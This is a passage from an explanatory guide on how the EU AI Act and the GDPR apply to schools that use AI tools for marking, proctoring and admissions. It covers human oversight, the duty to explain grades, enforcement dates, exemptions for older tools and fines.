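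An AI-text detector's score can unintentionally influence marking. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with an invented detector report. Teachers who read that the detection rate was 87% gave the paper lower marks, and lower ratings for originality, language and logical structure, than teachers who read 7%. Highlighting sentences in red strengthened several of these effects. The study used only one paper, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used such a tool, so experienced users might react differently. A university that wants to use a detector only for misconduct checks should have its staff finish marking before they open the report, because the score could otherwise affect the grade.

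### What real oversight takes

Neither experiment tested a remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* provides the nearest evidence, though not from teachers. In a classification task, 93% of people warned about AI errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. The warning also reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers on the Greek study, doubts that a general warning is enough. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that teachers need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail. The team is developing a training programme, but it hasn't been tested yet.

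The most promising practical method is dual marking, in which the teacher reads the work and makes notes before seeing anything from the AI, and then compares the two. Some participants used it in a year-long British pilot run by Jisc, which supports colleges and universities with technology. They were responding to a problem described in Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026). Participants found that markers drifted towards the AI's feedback, and that checking could shrink to a glance before clicking "next". Dual marking is a sensible response because a teacher who has already formed a view has a judgement to defend. However, the pilot was not an experiment, and Jisc gives no figures on how many errors the method prevents.

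Dual marking also takes time, and schools mostly buy marking software to save time. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Tom Moule of Jisc suggests that the benefit may be richer and faster feedback for the same effort. A school that has justified its purchase by the hours it will save should decide in advance how many of those hours it will spend on checking.

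Teachers who can't check everything equally should check most carefully where errors matter most. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's total marks on handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with the human marks. This means the AI and the human markers largely agreed on which students did better, not that they gave the same marks. The AI's marks were on average 0.68 higher, even though the researchers had given it detailed marking criteria. This makes no difference for most students, but it can turn a narrow fail into a pass. The paper recommends the system as an aid, not as a replacement for teachers when a student's total is near a grade boundary.

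Marks at the ends of the scale also need attention. The University of Cambridge reports that several AI systems pulled essay marks towards the middle. Essays that people had marked at 75 out of 100 lost several points, and those marked at 50 gained several. Flodén saw the same tendency in an older version of ChatGPT. Together with the Greek findings, this is a problem for strong students, because AI tends to mark them too harshly and teachers seem least likely to correct harsh AI marks.

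A school can also test its own oversight. If teachers change 30 of the 1,000 marks a program suggests, the program may be very good, or the teachers may not be paying attention. To find out, the school could mix in 20 of last year's scripts with deliberately wrong marks. If the teachers correct 8 of these, they catch about 40% of errors, and their 30 corrections suggest that they missed about 45 other errors (30 × 0.6 / 0.4). This assumes that the planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones. With only 20 scripts, the true number could be from about 17 to 130, so a larger sample would give a more precise estimate. The Act doesn't require such a test. A school that runs one should tell staff in advance and keep the results out of their appraisals.

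### Monitoring, stopping and reporting

The school must monitor the tool based on its instructions and report relevant experience to the provider. Article 26(5) adds stricter rules for two situations.

If a school has reason to think that a high-risk tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A single wrong mark wouldn't normally be enough. But if a university discovers that QuietHall, a fictional exam-monitoring program, flags students with darker skin three times as often as others, it should switch the program off, even in the middle of the exam period. It therefore needs a fallback, such as a list of available rooms and invigilators.

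The second is a serious incident, which includes deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and, most relevant to schools, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the university has already failed students because of the discriminatory flags, it probably has a serious incident. It must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules for providers in Article 73, which normally allow no more than 15 days.

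The wording about suspending the tool covers only use that follows the instructions, so it doesn't strictly apply if staff ignored them. The school has still broken its basic duty to follow the instructions, so it should stop and correct the results.

The school must keep the logs it controls for as long as the provider must keep its own, normally at least six months. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the school should have a contractual right to export them. A webcam recording isn't necessarily a log, so the six-month minimum may not cover the evidence a student needs. The university should keep the recording of a disputed exam until the dispute is over, and delete undisputed recordings on the schedule in its data protection assessment.

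### When an update changes how the tool assesses students

Most school software runs on the supplier's servers, and the supplier can change it overnight. *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, an essay by the doctoral researcher Biranchi Poudyal in Internet Policy Review, describes a hypothetical university that approves a tool only to draft feedback. A later update lets the tool propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software now supplies both the score and the reasons for it.

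The update makes the tool high-risk, so the supplier has to complete the provider's checks and registration before it offers the feature. The school remains a deployer, but it takes on all of a deployer's high-risk duties if it uses the feature. It should keep the feature switched off until it has done its impact assessment and, if it is a public authority, registered its use.

If a tool was already high-risk, it needs no new conformity assessment for changes that the supplier's earlier assessment covered, even though such an update may mark students differently. Poudyal proposes that universities renew their own academic approval after a tool moves from feedback to grading, takes on a new role in misconduct decisions, or has human intervention shifted to a later point in the assessment. This goes further than the Act, which has no concept of academic approval, but it is a good rule because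 a university has to be able to defend its grades as academic judgements as well as show that they comply with the law.

Poudyal's list doesn't cover an update that changes the marks a tool gives without changing its role. A school could keep a fixed set of a hundred old scripts, run them through each new version and compare the results with the previous ones. The contract should require notice of updates and rule them out during an exam period. Otherwise two equally good answers to the same question could get different marks because one was marked before an update and the other after it.

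### Telling staff and students

An employer that uses a high-risk system at the workplace must first inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it. Teachers who only use a marking program may not be "subject to" it, since it evaluates students. But if the program records how often each teacher overrules it, it can be used to compare teachers, and the school should inform them and their representatives. Teachers will want to know about the program in any case because it changes how they work, and national law on staff consultation may require more.

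The school must also inform people when it uses a high-risk tool to make decisions about them or to help make those decisions. This applies even when a teacher has the final say, since Article 26(11) expressly covers tools that only assist. The paragraph sets no form or deadline for the notice and doesn't mention parents. The GDPR partly fills the gap by requiring an organisation to explain how it uses personal data when it collects the data, in language a child can understand if it is addressing a child. It therefore makes sense to give the notice before the exam, or on the application form for an admissions tool.

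The notice should describe what the human does. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students tended to accept an automatic grader for practice but wanted a person to check marks that counted. Staff on their course already checked automatic marks in exams, which may have shaped this view. A notice could read:

> We use a computer program to help mark this exam. Your teacher reads and marks your answers first. The program then suggests its own marks, and your teacher decides whether to change anything. If you want to know how the program affected your grade, or if you disagree with the grade, you can write to the examinations office within four weeks of getting your results.

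### The right to an explanation

The notice tells students that the school uses an AI system, but not what the system did in their case. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the school based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must believe it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused university place or a failed final exam should qualify, but a poor mark in a weekly quiz probably won't.

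Article 86 covers decisions that teachers make after taking the program's suggestion into account, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automatic. It gives no right to a new mark and sets no deadline for a reply. A student who wants the grade changed has to use the school's appeal procedure or national law.

Suppose Lena got 57 points out of 100 in economics, one short of a "good", and asks why. Her school uses dual marking, and could reply as follows:

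> Dear Lena, you asked how we used AI to mark your economics exam. You got 57 points, and a "good" starts at 58. Your teacher marked your four answers before seeing the program's suggestions, and gave you 59 points. The program suggested 54. The two differed by at most a point on questions 1, 2 and 4, and your teacher left those marks unchanged. On question 3, your teacher gave 14 points and the program suggested 9. Your teacher read the answer again and lowered the mark to 12, because you explained why a rent cap can reduce the number of flats but not who gains from it, and the marking scheme requires both. Without the program, your teacher would probably not have reread the answer, and you would have got a "good". The program compares answers with our marking scheme and with sample answers that teachers have marked. According to its instructions, it is less reliable when a student uses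 examples from outside the course, as you did in question 3. You can see your exam, your teacher's first marks and the program's suggestions at the examinations office. Until 30 June, you can ask for another teacher to mark question 3 without seeing any of these marks.

Leaving out the third paragraph and saying only that a teacher made the final decision would conceal the program's role, which is the main thing Article 86 requires the school to explain. Many schools would be tempted to do this because the paragraph almost invites an appeal. A school can include it only if it has kept the teacher's first marks and the reasons for any changes. If teachers see the program's suggestion first, the school can't say what they would have decided without it.

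### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR has had a stricter rule since 2018. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's data protection authorities give university admissions as an example of a decision with such effects. An organisation may make such a decision solely by automated means only if this is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

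Having someone approve each result does not necessarily take a school's decisions outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that exception in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

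The ruling applies most directly to a testing company or national admissions service that scores applicants for universities. If universities nearly always reject anyone below a certain score, the company or service may be making the decision under Article 22, even if it calls its score a recommendation. The ruling fits less exactly inside a single school, because the supplier usually processes data on the school's behalf and nobody passes a score to an independent body. But the Court's reasoning suggests that token human review doesn't count. If a teacher confirms 300 suggested marks at four seconds each, a court could well conclude that the program graded the exam.

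Such a school may lack the legal basis it would need. Consent is a weak basis because a pupil can hardly refuse the school freely. Some countries have passed laws that allow automated decisions, as Sweden has for its municipalities. Under the GDPR's preamble, such decisions should not concern children, although this is not an absolute ban.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it partly overlaps with the GDPR. When Article 22 of the GDPR applies, a person can already ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice held in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied, and that sending a complex formula isn't enough. Lena's letter would be a reasonable model for an explanation under either right.

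| | When it applies | What the student gets |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | A high-risk tool makes decisions about the student or assists with them | Information that the school uses the tool |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | The school bases a significant decision on the tool's output, and the student considers the effect adverse | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision |
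| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | The decision is significant and fully automated, or possibly if a person follows the score almost without question | No such decision without a legal basis, and usually human review |

### What national authorities ask of schools

National guidance often covers more tools than Article 26 but is less precise about what to do with them. In Croatia, the national academic and research network published guidelines in February 2026 on AI in primary, secondary and vocational schools, according to *Croatia* (2026) from Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency. The guidelines cover responsible and "pedagogically grounded" use in general, so they also apply to tools such as tutors that fall outside the high-risk class. The Act doesn't require a tool to be educationally useful, so a marking program could comply without helping anyone to learn.

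Italy goes further than the Act on parental consent. Under Law 132 of 2025, a child under 14 may use AI only with the consent of whoever has parental responsibility. Article 26 of the Act requires the school to inform the child but doesn't require anyone's consent. The Italian rule concerns a child's own access to AI, so it clearly matters for an AI tutor that pupils log in to. It probably doesn't cover a program that only teachers use to mark pupils' work, although that program may affect the child more.

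In England, which is outside the EU, the exam regulator Ofqual (2026) restated in a working paper that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaches its rules. The AI Act contains no such ban. Under Article 26 alone, a program could mark 500 scripts while a trained person oversaw the process and read only some of them, though the GDPR might prevent this. Some universities elsewhere have set stricter limits. According to Internet Policy Review, the University of Sydney prohibits AI-generated marks in summative assessment, while the University of Melbourne lets AI support markers who review its output and remain responsible.

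It is unclear whether an EU country could copy Ofqual's rule for its own national exams. The AI Act's preamble says that member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. But the EU treaties leave the organisation of education to member states, and a rule that a teacher must decide every exam mark would exclude simple answer-key programs as well as AI.

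## When the duties begin and who enforces them

The AI Act applies to schools in stages between February 2025 and August 2030. Article 113 sets most of the dates, and Article 111 covers older systems. Osborne Clarke reproduces both articles as amended.

| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for a school |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and most of the bans | It must support its staff in learning about AI, and may not use AI that infers emotions from faces or voices |
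| 2 August 2025 | Chapters on national authorities and penalties | Its country should have a supervisor |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency, complaints and enforcement powers | Chatbots must identify themselves, and authorities can act on the emotion ban |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for education | Full duties for tools that are new or have changed significantly |
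| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older tools intended for public authorities | State schools must comply for their old tools too |

The ban on inferring emotions took effect 18 months before the chapter on market surveillance, which contains the powers to investigate and order corrections. On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced that enforcement of the bans would begin on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The ban covers old products as well as new ones, because the rules for older systems do not exempt them from it.

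### Whether anyone must register before December 2027

The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, the chapter on high-risk systems. The duty to register is in Article 49, which the European Commission's text of the Act places in Section 5, and the EU database is in Article 71, in another chapter. Neither is postponed, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* gives the same date. Taken alone, this would require a company that starts selling a marking program in May 2027 to register it seven months before having to test it.

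On the better reading, nobody has to register yet. Article 49 requires registration of high-risk systems and of listed tools that their providers consider exempt. Article 6 defines both groups, but it is in Section 1, which does not apply until December 2027. The Act has no other definition of a high-risk system, so for now no education tool is legally high-risk or exempt.

The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national diplomats, explains that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Rules outside the three postponed sections may already apply, but they "do not yet have practical effect". The Commission's example was the right to an explanation in Article 86, not registration, and the slides discuss its original proposal, which lawmakers later changed. The adopted text postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning still holds.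 Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, likewise expects the duty to report serious incidents, which is also outside those sections, to start in December 2027 for Annex III systems.

A strict reader could reply that, for AI in regulated products, the 2024 text postponed the classification rule "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation". The Omnibus replaced that phrase with a list of sections, which may suggest that lawmakers wanted the duties outside those sections to start on time.

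The registration forms make it hard to believe that registration is already required. A provider has to upload a declaration of conformity, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the database, which certifies that the system meets requirements that don't yet apply. A public school has to summarise an impact assessment that the law doesn't yet require. The database isn't open either. A careful provider can prepare its entry now, but waiting doesn't break the law.

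### Tools already on sale before the start date

The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027, but they will initially cover few of the tools that schools already use. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement and legacy system grace period* gives the same start date for this grace period.

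Recital 39 of the EU's amending regulation applies the grace period to the whole product, not only to copies already sold. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit in the EU before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without new duties or certificates, as long as the design stays the same. For online software, the "unit" is presumably a licence, though the recital doesn't specify this.

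Suppose that in March 2027 a company sells the first licence for GradeLamp, a fictional program that proposes marks for essays. In September 2028, a private university and a state school each buy a licence for the same version.

| | Private university | State school |
|---|---|---|
| September 2028, design unchanged | No high-risk duties for the university or the company | No high-risk duties for the school or the company |
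| Design changes significantly in 2029 | Duties begin for both | Duties begin for both |
| 2 August 2030, design still unchanged | Probably still no duties for the university | The school and the company must comply |

For now, neither institution has to organise human oversight under Article 26, tell students about the program or explain its role in a grade. The company does not need a conformity assessment or an entry in the database. The GDPR still applies in full, so both institutions need a data protection impact assessment and may not leave the decision to the program alone.

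This exemption could last indefinitely for the private university, because the 2030 date applies only to systems "intended to be used by public authorities". That phrase describes the system rather than the customer, and GradeLamp's maker also sells to state schools, so on a literal reading the private university would have to comply in 2030 too. The preamble of the 2024 Act justifies the special date by public accountability, which suggests that lawmakers had only public users in mind. The company would have to comply on either reading, so students at the private university would at least get a tested product. A company that sells only to private institutions would never have to comply unless it changed the system's design.

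The grace period also complicates the rule that public authorities may not use an unregistered high-risk system. If a state school can't find GradeLamp in the database in 2028, the product may be illegal, or it may be old enough for the grace period to cover it. The school should ask the supplier to state in writing when and where it first sold the tool, which version that was, and what has changed since. An invoice from before December 2027 is good evidence of an early sale.

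A school that starts using a practice tool to grade students in 2028 probably can't rely on the tool's age to avoid the high-risk duties. The tool was not high-risk when the company first sold it, so the high-risk system dates from 2028 and the school is its provider.

### What counts as a significant change

The Act does not define a "significant change" in design, but its 2024 preamble treats the term as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". That test depends partly on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment. Older tools never had one, so the remaining test for them is whether the change affects matters such as accuracy, bias and human oversight, or gives the tool a new purpose.

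GradeLamp's maker updates the program every month, so it would have to apply this test 12 times a year. Fixing the login page or translating the menus is not a significant change. Replacing the language model that reads the essays probably is, because it could change any student's mark. Adding a feature that recommends which pupils should move to an advanced course is also a significant change, since it gives the program a second listed use. The hardest updates to judge are small adjustments, such as to how strictly the program treats spelling.

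Small adjustments can also add up. If each monthly update changes the grade of 1% of scripts, and the changes don't cancel each other out, about 11% of scripts will get a different grade after a year and 21% after two, though no single update would look significant. A provider should therefore compare each version with the one it sold on 1 December 2027 rather than with last month's.

The rule gives suppliers a reason to leave old tools unchanged, because a company that installs a more accurate model has to go through the whole procedure, while a competitor that keeps a model from 2027 does not. Many suppliers won't have that choice, because they rent a model from another company that will eventually withdraw it.

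Recital 39 mentions only the provider's duties after a significant change, but Article 111(2) covers all "operators", which includes deployers such as schools. A private university could therefore acquire a full set of duties as soon as its supplier installs a new model. Its contract should require several months' notice of such changes, so that it can make its impact assessment and train its staff first. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines, the supplier decides first whether a change is significant, and an authority may disagree.

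### Why the EU postponed the duties

Recitals 2 and 40 of the amending regulation attribute the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities, and conclude that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs too much. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and had published only one standard by October 2026.

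The Commission had proposed that the duties begin after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers kept only the December 2027 date. This gives schools and suppliers a fixed date to plan around, but the duties will start even if most standards are still missing. The Commission said that guidelines would fill the gap in that case.

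The slides that explained this plan also weaken the argument from late standards, because they point out that providers can comply without using any.

Countries' delays in naming authorities are a better reason. Article 27 requires a school to send the results of its impact assessment to the market surveillance authority, which it can't do in a country that has not named one. A public school also could not have registered its use of an AI system in August 2026 without a working database.

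Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" that only gave Brussels more time. For schools, the criticism is fair. The Omnibus shortened a form and made two assessments easier to combine, but it left the four education entries and most of the duties as they were. A school that finds the duties too heavy today will probably still find them too heavy in December 2027. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, written by Philip Haynes of the University of Brighton for a research project, attributes the changes to the political debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

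The delay also means 16 more months in which software can mark students' exams or watch them at home without the Act's rules on testing, oversight and explanation. Under the 2024 text, only tools on the market before 2 August 2026 would have counted as old. Lawmakers moved that date along with the others, so tools first sold during those 16 months will also count as old, and at private institutions they may keep that status permanently. A supplier can get the same treatment for a new product by selling a single licence in November 2027. Lawmakers could have avoided this by leaving the date for old tools unchanged.

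### Which authority is responsible

Xinhua reports that national market surveillance authorities, the AI Office in the European Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement. The Supervisor covers only the EU's own institutions, so most schools will deal with their national authority.

Some countries took a long time to name an authority, although the chapter requiring them to do so has applied since 2 August 2025. Recital 40 mentions the delay but gives no number. Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor on 6 August 2026, four days after enforcement began, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Danes therefore had no way to complain, according to the headline. A school that doesn't know its authority should ask its education ministry now, because it will need to know where to send its impact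 assessment.

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The article makes exceptions for some areas, such as critical infrastructure and the courts, but not for education. If Google sold an essay grader built on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise it. If a start-up in Tallinn built a similar grader on Gemini, the Estonian authority would.

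This exclusive responsibility extends to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. A school that uses Google's grader would therefore answer to its national authority, while Google would answer to the AI Office. If the national authority finds that the marks are unfair to pupils who write in a second language, even when teachers follow the instructions, it can't order Google to fix the grader, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will act, so its answer may come after the exams are over.

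The AI Office will probably not have much time for schools. In December 2025 the Commission estimated that the new role would require the equivalent of 53 additional full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. Those staff also have to examine the world's most powerful models, so a biased essay grader is unlikely to be their first priority.

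### What authorities can do about a tool

Article 80 covers providers that wrongly declare their tools exempt. Suppose again that AdmitSort, the fictional file organiser, has started to predict who will enrol, but its maker still registers it as exempt. A student union reports this to the German authority. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that AdmitSort is high-risk, it must evaluate the tool against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. That requirement gives the guidelines more weight than their non-binding status suggests.

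If the authority concludes that AdmitSort is high-risk, it orders the company to comply and can set a deadline. It also informs the Commission and the other member states if universities elsewhere use the program. The company faces a fine if it misses the deadline. It also faces one if it deliberately misclassified the tool to avoid the rules, even if it later complies. A company that corrects an honest mistake in time therefore has little risk of a fine under this article, which makes it tempting to claim the exemption in doubtful cases and wait to see whether anyone objects.

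Article 80 covers only tools that the provider has declared exempt. It doesn't cover tools that the provider says fall outside the education entries altogether, as the maker of an adaptive tutor would. For those tools, an authority would have to use Article 79, the general procedure for systems that put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If the authority finds a breach, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the provider does too little, the authority can keep the system off the national market. That measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months.

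Article 83 sets a simpler procedure for missing paperwork. If the authority finds, for example, no CE marking, declaration of conformity or database entry, it tells the provider to fix the problem and can take the product off the market if the provider doesn't. Under Article 82, an authority can act even against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights. That could matter for exam monitoring, since the Act sets no maximum rate of false accusations.

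Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and similar authorities can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or the school if necessary. If the documents don't settle whether a high-risk system breaches fundamental rights, the body that requested them can ask for a technical test. A test would have helped in Robin Pocornie's complaint about Proctorio, because one student can't show how software treats a whole group. Tests are possible only in countries that have a market surveillance authority with the staff to run them.

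### Who can complain

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. They don't have to be personally affected, so this includes parents, student unions and rival companies. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, such as a teacher whose school ignores the instructions for its marking program.

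Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account in its supervision. But the article doesn't entitle anyone to a decision or set a deadline. The GDPR right to complain is stronger because people can go to court if a data protection authority leaves their complaint unanswered for three months, though neither kind of authority re-marks exams.

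The Act is now also on the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions, which may help students who share a complaint about a private college or a commercial exam provider. It would probably not have helped the families in Gothenburg, because these actions are for claims against businesses, and the city's school authority is not a business.

### Fines

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each as an amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover.

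| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned system, such as one that infers pupils' emotions | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Breaking a provider's duties, or a deployer's duties under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion that sold an untested exam-monitoring program could therefore be fined up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000 for the same breach. When it sets the actual fine, the authority must consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional, and whether the offender reported it. It must also take account of fines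 that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, for instance under data protection law.

Article 99's list includes Article 26 but leaves out two of the duties that matter most to students: the impact assessment in Article 27 and the duty to give explanations in Article 86. A school that never assesses the impact of its exam software, or refuses to explain a grade, can therefore face only whatever penalties its own country has laid down. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any provision that applies to them.

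Each country also decides how far authorities may fine public bodies. If a country rules out such fines, its state schools would face only orders, warnings and similar measures, while a private school could in principle be fined millions for the same breach. One argument for exempting state schools is that a fine takes money from the pupils the law is meant to protect, and an order to switch the program off would help them more. But an authority can give that order only if it learns of the problem, and a school that can't be fined has less reason to look for one.

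Nobody can be fined under the Act over a high-risk education tool until the duties begin, so the best guide to enforcement for now is data protection law, which also lets each country decide whether and how far public bodies can be fined. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for a trial of facial recognition to record 22 pupils' attendance. The families had agreed to it, but the authority held that pupils depend too much on their school to consent freely. In 2021 the Italian authority fined Bocconi, a private university in Milan, €200,000 over its use of online proctoring software.
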